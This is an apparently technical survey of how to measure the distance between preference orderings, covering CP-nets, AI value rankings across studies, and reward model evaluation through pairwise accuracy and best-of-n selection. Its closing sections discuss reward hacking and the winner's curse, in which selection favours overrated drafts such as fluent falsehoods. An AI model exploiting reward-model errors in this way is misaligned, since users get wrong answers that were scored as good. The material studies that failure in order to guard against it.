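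A system that settles unranked pairs differently each time can also end up with something worse than it started with. It might replace *d*⁺ with *c*, since the target doesn't rank them, and later replace *c* with *d* for the same reason. Neither replacement violates the target, but the target ranks *d* below *d*⁺. A system that makes a series of related choices therefore needs a rule that takes its earlier choices into account.

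Another solution is to defer to a person, if one is available. In the game Benavoli and colleagues describe, the robot defers more often when it is uncertain about several standards instead of one. Deferring often may be acceptable for a high-stakes decision, but users would soon tire of an assistant that asked them to choose between drafts of every reply.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to gaps in a system's behaviour than to gaps in its target. An evaluator who sees a gap in the target knows that either choice is acceptable or that nobody has decided yet, and the system can still have a rule for choosing.

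### Rules in place of lists

Designers cannot list every option when each option combines many features. Ten features with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations and more than half a million pairs. Rules such as "if it rains, prefer the train to the bicycle" are easier to state.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact way of writing such rules. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a diagram showing which features affect preferences about others, with a table of preferences for each feature. Each preference applies when everything else is equal. For example, a rule for preferring the train in the rain applies to two journeys that differ only in the means of transport, so it doesn't rank an expensive train journey against a cheap bicycle ride.

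Their first example has two features, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These three rules rank all four dinners:

fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white.

The first and last comparisons come from the wine rules, and the middle one from the soup rule with red wine held fixed. So fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right wine, although the diner never compared those dinners directly.

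If the diner preferred white wine with either soup, fish soup with white wine would still be best and vegetable soup with red wine would be worst, but the rules would not rank fish soup with red wine against vegetable soup with white wine. Each of those two dinners is better in one respect, and rules that hold everything else equal don't determine which respect matters more. A CP-net without circular dependencies therefore usually gives a partial order.

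### The distance between two sets of rules

The number of rules that differ would be a poor measure of distance because some rules affect far more pairs than others. In the example, reversing the soup rule changes the order of four of the six pairs of dinners. Reversing the rule for wine with vegetable soup changes the order of only one pair and makes another unranked.

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares the partial orders that the rules produce. It uses the Kendall distance with a penalty *p* of at least ½ for each pair that only one order ranks, divided by the number of pairs that at least one order ranks. With *p* = ½, reversing the soup rule gives a distance of 4/6 = 0.67, and reversing the wine rule gives 1.5/6 = 0.25.

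This distance is hard to compute for larger CP-nets. Even deciding whether it is zero takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Loreggia and colleagues therefore propose two approximations that work from the preference tables without building the full orders.

The first, O-CPD, applies when both CP-nets can list their features in a common order so that each feature depends only on earlier ones. It turns each partial order into a strict ranking by a fixed procedure and calculates how many pairs differ. With *m* two-valued features, each differing entry in a feature's table reverses

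2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *q*)

pairs, where *f* is the number of features later in the list and *q* the number of features that affect this one. For the soup rule, *m* = 2, *f* = 1 and *q* = 0, which gives 4 pairs out of 6, exactly the true distance. For the wine rule, *f* = 0 and *q* = 1, which gives 1 pair out of 6, or 0.17 instead of 0.25. The error comes from the unranked pair, which the procedure puts in the same order as the original rules do.

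The second approximation, I-CPD, does not require a common order of features. It counts the pairs that the differing entries reverse directly and some of the pairs that change as a result.

Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations, O-CPD and I-CPD, on 1,000 randomly generated CP-nets for each size from two to nine features. They repeatedly took three CP-nets and used each approximation to determine which of the first two was closer to the third. O-CPD gave a different answer from the true distance about 9 per cent of the time, and I-CPD about 13 per cent. On CP-nets without a common feature order, I-CPD's mean percentage error was about 7 per cent. The paper's formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so the typical error for a single pair may be larger. At nine features, computing the true distance took about 33 seconds and the approximations took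 27 milliseconds.

Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained a neural network to estimate the distance from the rules. They generated 1,000 random CP-nets for most sizes from three to seven features, and trained on pairs from 90 per cent of them with the true distances as answers. They compared three versions of the network with I-CPD:

| Test | Neural network | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|
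| Mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.024 to 0.047 | 0.037 to 0.058 |
| Mean error when sorting distances into ten bands | 0.25 to 0.38 bands | 0.33 to 0.45 bands |
| Time per comparison at seven features | 0.14 milliseconds | 4.65 milliseconds |

The network's estimates had a smaller mean absolute error than I-CPD's at every size, but the network was less consistent at choosing the correct band. The network's F-score, which combines two kinds of classification accuracy and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.65 and 0.75, compared with about 0.19 for random guessing. At seven features, one version was off by an average of 0.38 bands, compared with 0.33 for I-CPD.

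Both studies used random rules because suitable real data were lacking or hard to obtain in sufficient quantity. Few random pairs of CP-nets are very close together or very far apart, so the network had little training data at either end of the scale. A well-aligned system should be close to its target, where the network had the fewest training examples.

### Deciding when to override preferences

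In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe how such a distance could limit what an AI system does. Their proposal, developed with Loreggia and Venable, uses one CP-net for a person's preferences and another for ethical priorities. Loreggia and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee whose preferences about candidates must be checked against laws and diversity guidelines.

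The system measures the approximate distance between the two CP-nets. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. If it is above the threshold, the system works down the person's ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, determines what is acceptable.

Suppose the dinner rules are the person's preferences, and a doctor's advice supplies the priorities. The doctor prefers vegetable soup to fish soup but agrees about which wine goes with each. The distance between the two orderings is 0.67, which is above a threshold of 0.3, so the system would not serve fish soup with white wine. It would move down the person's list instead, and if the second threshold were strict enough, it would stop at the doctor's first choice, vegetable soup with red wine.

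Because the distance counts pairs, the first threshold can miss a disagreement about the option the system will choose. Suppose the doctor agrees about the soup but disagrees about one wine rule. If the disagreement is about wine with vegetable soup, both still rank fish soup with white wine first. If it is about wine with fish soup, the doctor ranks fish soup with red wine first. The distance is 0.25 in both cases, which is below the threshold, so the system serves fish soup with white wine. In the second case, that contradicts the doctor's advice even though the doctor's preferred dinner was available. A check on the chosen option would catch the conflict if it ran even when the overall distance was small.

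## Estimating the distance for a language model

An evaluator has to construct a language model's preference ordering before measuring its distance from the target. This means choosing the options, questioning the model about them, deciding what to do with contradictory or invalid answers, and building an ordering from the rest. Each of these decisions can change the measured distance, sometimes by more than switching to another model would.

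### Choosing the options and the question

The number of options largely determines how many questions the model must answer. Karnysheva and colleagues tested how well language models could judge which of 40 personal objects, such as an umbrella or a laptop, mattered most to a driver in a given situation. Forty objects make 780 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 1,560 questions for one situation and 35,880 for all 23 situations in the study.

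Scoring each of 40 objects separately takes only 40 questions per situation, but a short scale produces many ties. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had models rate school lessons on scales of 1 to 3 and 1 to 7. On a three-point scale, a model that rates 40 lessons has to tie at least 247 of the 780 pairs.

Asking for the whole ranking takes a single question, but the model has to return every object exactly once. In the car study, GPT-4 did this in 7 of the 23 situations, Gemini in 2 and Llama 2 in none. These were 2023 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

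Values such as honesty and autonomy need a different approach, because a model can only choose between them in a situation where they conflict. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) wrote ten scenarios, one for each pair among safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In the scenario for helpfulness and autonomy, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and asks for a letter resigning immediately. The assistant can either talk the user through the consequences first (helpfulness) or write the letter (autonomy).

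When each pair of values has only one scenario, an evaluator can't tell whether a choice reflects the two values or the details of the story. To look into this, Mitic and colleagues sorted the four autonomy scenarios by stakes. The earliest DeepSeek model they tested chose autonomy in 18 of 27 low-stakes trials and in none of 35 high-stakes trials, which suggests it deferred to users only when little could go wrong. But the high-stakes scenarios set autonomy against safety and honesty, while the low-stakes ones set it against helpfulness and equity. A fixed ranking with safety and honesty above autonomy, and helpfulness and equity below it, would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would need high-stakes and low-stakes scenarios for the same pair of values.

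### Contradictory and invalid answers

A language model's answer can depend on which option comes first in the question. Evaluators therefore ask about each pair twice, swapping the options. If the model's choice changes with the order, they can record a tie or discard the pair. The two studies follow different rules:

| The model's two answers | Karnysheva and colleagues | Mitic and colleagues |
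|---|---|---|
| *x* both times | *x* > *y* | counts for *x* |
| *x* once, *y* once | tie | discard |
| *x* once, "neither" once | tie | discard |
| *x* once, invalid once | *x* > *y* | discard |
| invalid both times | unranked | discard |

Recording a tie makes sense if a changed answer means the two options are close. That seems to be true of people. Mitic and colleagues gave 1,649 participants in the United States the same ten scenarios twice each, and participants took nine seconds longer on pairs where they changed their answer. For a model, a changed answer may only reflect a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. That tendency would change answers on easy pairs as well as close ones, so evaluators can check for it by including some pairs with an obvious answer.

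Discarding changed answers makes a model look more decided than it is. In the scenario that sets helpfulness against equity, the models changed their answers 30 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the remaining answers favoured helpfulness. Counting the changed answers as ties would give helpfulness 46 per cent and equity 25 per cent. Mitic and colleagues also left 4 of their 27 models out of the main comparison because their answers were too inconsistent, so the results describe only the more consistent models.

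Invalid answers can distort an average too. When GPT-4 ranked all 40 objects in one list, it kept an average of 94 per cent of the driver's strict preferences, the best score in the car study. That average covers only the seven of 23 situations in which it returned a valid list. Counting the other 16 as zero would lower the score to 29 per cent.

### From answers to an ordering

The simplest way to build an ordering is to give each option one point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie, then sort by points. Karnysheva and colleagues compare this with a method that merges cycles. It draws an arrow from each option to every option it beats or ties with. If the arrows lead from *x* to *y* and back, by any route, the method ties *x* and *y*.

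Merging cycles can turn one contradictory answer into many ties. Suppose a model ranks the five replies exactly as the target does, except that its two answers about *a* and *e* contradict each other. Ranking the replies by their points (3.5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5) still gives the target order, so the distance is 0. Merging cycles instead ties all five, because arrows lead from *a* down to *e* and the tie leads back to *a*. The penalised Kendall distance, which adds 0.5 for each pair tied in only one ordering, is then 5 out of 10.

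A Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores that best explain how often each option wins. The fitted scores make each option's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If the evaluator compares every pair equally often, the fit gives the same order as a count of individual wins. The orders can differ if some options face stronger opponents than others, because the fit accounts for opponents' strength.

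Data from Mitic and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. The next table gives the majority choice in each scenario among participants and among the pooled answers of 23 models, excluding answers that changed with the order.

| Values in conflict | Participants' majority | Models' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, helpfulness | safety, 57% | safety, 92% |
| Safety, honesty | honesty, 53% | safety, 52% |
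| Safety, autonomy | autonomy, 55% | safety, 86% |
| Safety, equity | safety, 58% | equity, 61% |
| Helpfulness, honesty | honesty, 72% | honesty, 87% |
| Helpfulness, autonomy | helpfulness, 64% | helpfulness, 98% |
| Helpfulness, equity | helpfulness, 52% | helpfulness, 65% |
| Honesty, autonomy | honesty, 62% | honesty, 99% |
| Honesty, equity | honesty, 57% | equity, 85% |
| Autonomy, equity | autonomy, 74% | equity, 70% |

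Neither set of majorities forms a ranking. Participants chose autonomy over safety, safety over helpfulness, and helpfulness over autonomy. The models chose safety over helpfulness, helpfulness over equity, and equity over safety. These cycles come from pooling, so they don't show that any single participant or model has cyclic preferences.

The table below shows the results of applying four methods to these same percentages, again using the penalised distance. The Bradley–Terry row is calculated as if every pair were equally common.

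| Method | Participants | Models | Distance (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare majorities pair by pair | no ranking | no ranking | 5 |
| Count pairs won | honesty > safety ~ helpfulness ~ autonomy > equity | safety ~ equity > honesty ~ helpfulness > autonomy | 6.5 |
| Merge cycles | honesty > safety ~ helpfulness ~ autonomy > equity | safety ~ equity ~ honesty ~ helpfulness > autonomy | 4.5 |
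| Bradley–Terry | honesty > safety > autonomy > helpfulness > equity | safety > equity > honesty > helpfulness > autonomy | 5 |

The same answers give distances from 4.5 to 6.5, depending on the method. Even the two methods that give 5 count different pairs as discordant. The pair-by-pair comparison counts safety and autonomy as a discordant pair, whereas both Bradley–Terry rankings put safety above autonomy.

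Mitic and colleagues count three scenarios in which the models' majority opposes the participants'. Their percentages show five, although one of the extra two, which sets safety against honesty, is close to an even split.

### The car assistant

Karnysheva and colleagues envisioned a voice assistant that can detect which objects are in the car. If the driver is heading for a park in the rain without an umbrella, the assistant might suggest packing one. The target preferences came from a single reference user, who sorted the 40 objects into up to four groups of equal value in each situation, averaging 3.56 groups.

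The study tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. It measured strict preference overlap, which is the share of the user's strict preferences that a model keeps, and penalised Kendall distance (lower is better).

| Method | Strict preferences kept (GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2) | Penalised Kendall distance (GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins and ties | 85%, 84%, 68% | 241.5, 253.5, 254.1 |
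| Merge cycles | 14%, 11%, 1% | 170.7, 167.4, 176.9 |
| Rate each object separately | 67%, 58%, 54% | 191.6, 208.0, 182.1 |
| Use raw pairwise answers | 80%, 76%, 21% | not reported |

Counting wins kept far more of the user's preferences than merging cycles did, yet merging cycles gave the lower distance for every model because it produced more ties. With GPT-4, counting wins sorted the 40 objects into 24.5 groups on average, while merging cycles produced about two. With Llama 2, merging cycles produced 1.04 groups on average, which means that all 40 objects were tied in 22 of the 23 situations and split into two groups in the other.

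Llama 2's merged ordering therefore expressed almost no preferences, but its distance of 176.9 was lower than any result from counting wins. An ordering that ties everything adds half a point of distance for each pair that the user ranks, so the user must have ranked about 354 of the 780 pairs and tied the other 426. A model that kept all 354 strict preferences but broke every tie would add half a point for each of the 426 tied pairs. Its distance would be 213, which is higher than that of an ordering with no preferences, even though it never contradicts the user's ranking.

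Changing the penalty wouldn't help, because it multiplies both totals. Six of the nine distances in the table are worse than about 177, the score an assistant would get by treating every object as equally good. So the result reflects the measure more than the models, and it would apply equally to newer models.

Merging cycles is also fragile when there are many objects. For the top object to stay separate, none of its 39 comparisons can produce a tie or a reversal. If each comparison had a random 5 per cent chance of producing one, the top object would stay separate only 14 per cent of the time. The top two would stay separate from the other 38 about 2 per cent of the time, because that requires 76 comparisons without a tie or a reversal. Real errors are probably more common between objects of similar value, which would make merging somewhat less severe.

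Counting how often each object wins makes better use of noisy answers than taking the raw answers directly. With the same prompt, Llama 2's raw answers kept 21 per cent of the user's strict preferences, while counting wins kept 68 per cent. Each object's win count combines 39 comparisons, so mistakes on individual pairs tend to cancel out.

How much the broken ties matter depends on how the assistant uses the ordering. If it only has to suggest the best available object, it can suggest either of two equally good ones without making a mistake. An assistant that tied everything and picked at random would suggest the worse object on about 23 per cent of pairs, while one with the perfect strict ranking never would. But if the driver has already packed a raincoat, an assistant that ranks the umbrella higher might still tell the driver to fetch the umbrella, whereas one that ties the two would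 not.

Karnysheva and colleagues report results for the best-scoring prompts they found, so the scores are probably better than they would be in new situations. The best prompt could also differ between the two measures. GPT-4's 85 per cent and its distance of 241.5, for example, come from different prompts.

### How models rank principles and values

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* infers how people and models rank 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from their choices between whole answers. GPT-4o first judges which of two answers better follows each principle. In one example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. An annotator who prefers the aspirin answer gives helpfulness a win over referral. The study uses these wins to fit a score for each principle, with the same formula as Bradley–Terry,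 and ranks the principles by score.

The target is the ranking implied by human annotators' choices in two public datasets, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The next table gives each model's normalised Kendall distance from that ranking as a percentage, with standard errors.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 ± 5.1 | 25.1 ± 3.6 |
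| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6 ± 6.0 | 22.2 ± 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 ± 6.5 | 16.1 ± 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 ± 7.0 | 42.3 ± 6.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.0 ± 5.0 | 51.3 ± 6.7 |

A random ranking of 21 principles would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. On HH-RLHF, DeepSeek-V3 was therefore no closer to the annotators than a random ranking, but on PKU-SafeRLHF it was the closest of the five. The difference probably comes from the targets. Annotators of the harmlessness data gave "be helpful" one of the lowest priorities, while the general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF are closer to its helpfulness labels than to its safety labels.

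Reward models trained on each dataset came closer, at 14 to 21 per cent. Using them to train Llama-3 and Mistral didn't clearly help. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3 went from 69.0 to 71.2 per cent and Mistral from 39.1 to 43.9, but both changes are smaller than the standard errors.

The question annotators are asked also changes the target. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The helpfulness ranking is 25.6 per cent away from the overall ranking, and the safety ranking is 32.1 per cent away. Asking people a different question changed the ranking by about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o.

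GPT-4o's role as judge also affects the study's measure of how often an annotator rejects an answer that at least one principle favours and none opposes. GPT-4o rejected such answers in less than 1 per cent of cases, compared with 28.9 per cent for the human annotators of HH-RLHF. Its low rate mostly shows that its choices are consistent with its own judgements of which answer each principle favoured.

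Mitic and colleagues compare models with the whole range of people's rankings instead of a single target. Of the 23 models, nine ranked safety first, seven honesty and seven equity. None ranked autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37 per cent of participants did. In five of six model families, the newest version gave autonomy less weight than the oldest did.

These rankings are more informative than the weights they are based on. A value's weight is its share of all the model's consistent choices. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so one that won every time would get a weight of about 0.4. The highest weight any model gave safety was 0.394, close to this maximum. The maximum also largely explains Mitic and colleagues' finding that no model gives any value more than half the total weight.

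### One set of ratings, two targets

Hardy and Kim gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. The models rated aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. Hardy and Kim then used Kendall's τ to compare each model's ordering of the lessons with two targets. One was the ratings of trained experts who watched the lessons on video. The other was an estimate of how much the teacher's students learned that year compared with what their earlier results predicted.

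Models whose ratings matched the experts' more closely did not match the learning gains more closely, and often matched them less. The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts. Combining models didn't help, and even when three gave a lesson the same rating, the correlation with learning was often worse than for single models. Several models may therefore share a mistaken ordering, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

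The experts' own ratings predicted learning only slightly, with a τ between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four aspects that Hardy and Kim analysed. Without ties, a τ of 0.12 would mean ordering 56 per cent of pairs correctly. These values are low partly because a short rating of one aspect of a lesson contains little information about a year's learning. A model with a τ of 0.1 would look poor on its own, but it would be about as good as the experts.

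Hardy and Kim also estimated how much a developer could reduce the error by changing the model or the prompt. They measured error as the squared difference between standardised ratings and learning gains, not with τ. The choice of model explained about 7 per cent of the variation in error, and the choice of prompt about 2 per cent. They conclude that switching models or prompts is unlikely to bring reliable improvement.

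Another 19 per cent of the variation came from how particular models rated particular aspects of particular lessons, and 14 per cent from how particular combinations of model and prompt rated particular lessons. A new model or prompt can therefore change many individual ratings without making them more accurate overall.

### Noise and error bars

Random errors usually make a good model look further from its target than it is. Suppose a model gives the target's answer 90 per cent of the time on every pair. Its usual answers all match the target, so its distance should be 0. But if the evaluator asks about each pair once, the measured distance averages 0.1. Taking the majority of five independent answers per pair reduces that average to less than 0.01.

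Repeating a question often doesn't give independent answers, because evaluators often run models at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer each time. Mitic and colleagues instead used each scenario in its original wording and in 20 paraphrases, which makes 420 questions per model with both orders. Within a model, the weights from single wordings differed by 0.16 on average, almost as much as the 0.17 between models. Evaluators therefore can't reliably tell two models apart with one wording, but averaging over all 21 reduces the standard error to 0.035.

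That error bar covers changes in wording but not in the scenarios, since the story is the same in all 21 versions. A new set of ten scenarios could shift the results by more than the error bar. Similarly, the standard errors in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* come from recalculating the results on random resamples of the data, so they don't account for systematic mistakes by GPT-4o as judge.

Some findings also take many more questions to establish than others. Mitic and colleagues simulated each model answering only as many questions as a human participant did. In 96.7 per cent of the simulations, no model put autonomy first, but the finding that no model puts helpfulness first held in only 17 per cent.

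Noise in the target has a similar effect to noise in the model. To estimate the noise in the target, an evaluator can split the human data in half, build a ranking from each half and measure the distance between the two rankings. If the model is no further from the target than these rankings are from each other, the measured distance may be mostly noise.

None of these studies asked models to pick one option from a menu of three or more, so using the models' orderings to predict choices from larger menus requires an extra assumption. An evaluator who cares about those choices could skip the ordering and instead draw menus in the proportions expected in use, have the model pick from each, and report the share of picks that the target rules out. This method needs more checks for position effects than pairwise comparison does, because three options can appear in six orders.

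## Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n choice in reward models

Developers already test reward models with pairwise benchmarks, which measure accuracy on pairs of answers, and best-of-*n* tests, which check only which of *n* answers gets the highest score. They use the results to choose a reward model for picking among an assistant's drafts or for training the assistant. A test that predicts success at one of these tasks may not predict success at the other.

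### A benchmark score as a distance

RewardBench, an early and widely used pairwise benchmark, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each. Its score is a reward model's pairwise accuracy, so if there are no ties, one minus the score is a Kendall distance weighted by the mix of test pairs.

Each prompt has its own possible answers and its own target ordering. RewardBench samples one pair per prompt, so its score reflects an average distance across prompts. A score of 90 per cent could mean that the model misorders a tenth of the pairs for every prompt, or that it reverses the entire ordering for a tenth of the prompts and makes no mistakes on the rest. In the second case, the model would pick the worst available answer for each prompt in that tenth.

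Experiments with real reward models confirm that the mix of test pairs can determine which model scores higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on answers from the language model they planned to improve, and another on answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. On pairs of the language model's answers, the first scored 66.0 per cent and the second 58.7 per cent. On pairs from UltraFeedback, the scores were 63.0 and 76.2 per cent.

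Rerunning a benchmark adds little noise by comparison. *Poolwise* (2026) reproduced published scores on RewardBench and its successor to within one point in twelve comparisons covering seven models. The paper is about selecting answers from a pool that covers many prompts, a use that these benchmarks leave out. A developer who keeps the top-scoring 30 per cent of such a pool relies on comparisons between answers to different prompts, which RewardBench never tests.

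### Best-of-n as a choice from a menu

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that in best-of-n selection the reward model only ranks the available drafts. Selection goes wrong when the target ordering ranks a different draft first.

M1, which swaps the two correct replies, orders 90 per cent of the ten pairs correctly. M3, which reverses the last three replies, orders 70 per cent correctly. To compare them on best-of-n, suppose that each draft is equally likely to be any of the five replies and that drafts can repeat. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's answers often cluster around a few distinct answers with different wording, so repeats are realistic.

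M1 picks wrongly when the drafts include both *a* and *b*, which has probability 1 − 2 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.6ⁿ. M3 picks wrongly when the drafts include neither *a* nor *b* but at least two of the other replies, which has probability 0.6ⁿ − 3 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Number of drafts | M1 picks wrongly | M3 picks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 31% | 12% |
| 8 | 68% | 2% |
| 16 | 94% | 0.03% |

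M1 is better with two drafts, the models tie with three, and M3 is better with four or more. With 16 drafts, M1 almost always makes the wrong choice, even though it has much higher pairwise accuracy.

As the number of drafts grows, more weight falls on the top of the ranking, as it does with larger menus in general. Suppose each draft has a chance *q* of being better than both of two replies. The order of those two can matter only if none of the *n* drafts is better than both, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 10 per cent, this probability is 81 per cent for two drafts, 19 per cent for 16 and 0.003 per cent for 100.

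The best answer available depends on what the assistant can write. Suppose a question is so hard that *a* and *b* each make up only 1 per cent of drafts, while *c*, *d* and *e* make up the rest in equal shares. With 16 drafts, M1 now picks wrongly 2 per cent of the time and M3 72 per cent. A best-of-n result therefore depends on both the reward model and the language model that wrote the drafts.

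### Predicting best-of-n results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether pairwise accuracy predicts how well a reward model selects drafts. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the target and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 comparisons.

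For each comparison, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs and how much selecting with the copy improved the chosen answers, as a share of the improvement from selecting with the target. Spearman's correlation between the two measures was 0.75, so accuracy was informative, but copies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different improvements.

In another experiment, with five answers per prompt, Wen and colleagues compared several measures as predictors of best-of-n results. Kendall's τ had a correlation of 0.665 with the results and a best-of-five test had 0.666, so testing choices directly was no better than counting pairs. This may be because the experiment reversed labels at random, which probably spreads errors across the whole ranking. M1 and M3 give different results on the two measures because their errors are concentrated in different places.

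With only one pair per prompt, the correlation was 0.635. Five answers to one prompt contain ten pairs, so adding answers is an efficient way to enlarge a test. Even when Wen and colleagues limited the number of comparisons annotators could make, more answers per prompt improved the prediction of best-of-n results, although the gain soon shrank.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones than when they included the best answers. This doesn't fit the idea that the top of the ranking matters most. They attribute the result to best-of-n being a fairly mild form of selection, which would make the result less relevant to choosing among very large numbers of drafts.

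The subject of the test prompts mattered more than the choice of measure. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at 0.24 to 0.34.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced most pairs with sets of four answers, only one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. They ran 113 reward models on the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, then had each model choose among 16 draft answers to each question from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The Pearson correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on those tests was 0.87.

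Malik and colleagues' design probably made the correlation higher than many developers would find in their own products. The benchmark and most of the seven tests mark answers right or wrong, so they don't penalise an error like M1's swap of two correct replies. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak language model to write the drafts. Stronger models wrote so many correct drafts that the choice of reward model made less difference.

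*RewardBench 2* tests reward models separately on questions with several correct answers, using 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. An ordering alone cannot show whether a model meets the second requirement.

More recent work suggests that large reversals like the one between M1 and M3 may be uncommon among existing models. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise and best-of-n accuracy for six combinations of model and scoring method. Both measures rank the six in the same order, except that the top two, whose scores are nearly equal, swap places. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 69.97 per cent on pairs and 49.16 per cent on best-of-n, while Qwen3-235B, which ranks all the answers in one list, scores 69.77 and 49.27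 per cent.

Skywork and Qwen3-235B differ much more in how stable their rankings are than in accuracy. When *RMGAP* paraphrased the prompts, Skywork's ranking consistency was 58 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Neither kind of accuracy measures this stability.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences, finds a much weaker link with best-of-n performance. The Spearman correlation between the ranking of reward models on the benchmark and their ranking by best-of-n performance is 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of the two older benchmarks in the comparison.

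The apparent strength of that link also depends on the measure used to compare the two rankings of reward models. Rank-biased overlap, the measure designed for search results, gives 0.57. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, another search measure that emphasises the top places, gives 0.92. A reader who saw only the 0.92 could easily overestimate how useful the benchmark is for choosing a reward model.

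### Why the winning answer is often overrated

Pairwise benchmarks measure a reward model's errors on ordinary answers, but best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overrated answers are therefore more common among selected answers than among candidates in general, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

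Suppose 99 per cent of an assistant's drafts have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The other 1 per cent are fluent falsehoods with a true value of 0, but the reward model scores them 11. It misorders a pair only when exactly one of the drafts is a fluent falsehood, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98 per cent. Across all drafts, its scores are too high by an average of only 0.11 points.

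| Number of drafts | Chance of sending a fluent falsehood | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 47% | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 10.9 | 0.8 |

More drafts improve the answer users receive up to a point. Beyond that, the chosen draft's score keeps rising while its true value falls. With 64 drafts, the reward model scores the chosen draft an average of 5.2 points too high, nearly fifty times its average error on ordinary drafts.

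Errors of a different kind do less damage. Wen and colleagues analyse a model in which each score is the true value plus independent noise, with both following a normal distribution. Let *s* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values. If we measure both from their averages, the winner's true value is on average *s* times its score. Pairwise accuracy also depends only on *s*:

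accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√*s*) / π.

A reward model with 75 per cent accuracy has *s* = ½, so half of the winning draft's apparent advantage is due to noise. Yet extra drafts never make its choices worse on average. With 256 drafts, the true value of its chosen draft is still about two standard deviations above average, whereas the reward model with 98 per cent accuracy would almost always choose a fluent falsehood.

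Wen and colleagues compared this theory with their trained reward models. As selection became stronger, the true value of the selected answers hardly fell for some models but clearly fell for others with similar accuracy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise and then a fall in true value as a common pattern in best-of-n, and proposes a more pessimistic way of selecting answers that doesn't require retraining the reward model.

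*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains when the fall happens by comparing the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions, and correct answers score higher on average. If the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, the highest scores will come from incorrect answers once there are enough drafts. The paper derives a warning sign that developers can calculate from the scores alone, although it needs further testing in cases where the scores do not separate correct from incorrect answers.

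*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) started with accurate scores and corrupted only those at the top of the range, so that better answers there received lower scores. Best-of-n became more vulnerable to these errors as the number of drafts increased, and a softer selection rule reduced the damage.

The other experiment used errors that arose in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with between 1 and 405 drafts per prompt. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave the highest scores to the drafts it ranked first. A separate reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, scored those drafts lower than the ones the other two models ranked first. The proxy could also have made mistakes, but the result is what the winner's curse predicts.

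Fresh test data doesn't solve the problem if it also consists of ordinary answers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on average, well calibrated and checked on separate data. The option chosen using its predictions still delivers none of the predicted benefit, because selection leads to a region where data were sparse and the predictions were wrong. A better check for best-of-n is to run the selection with the intended number of drafts and have people grade the winners.

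### Predicting the results of training

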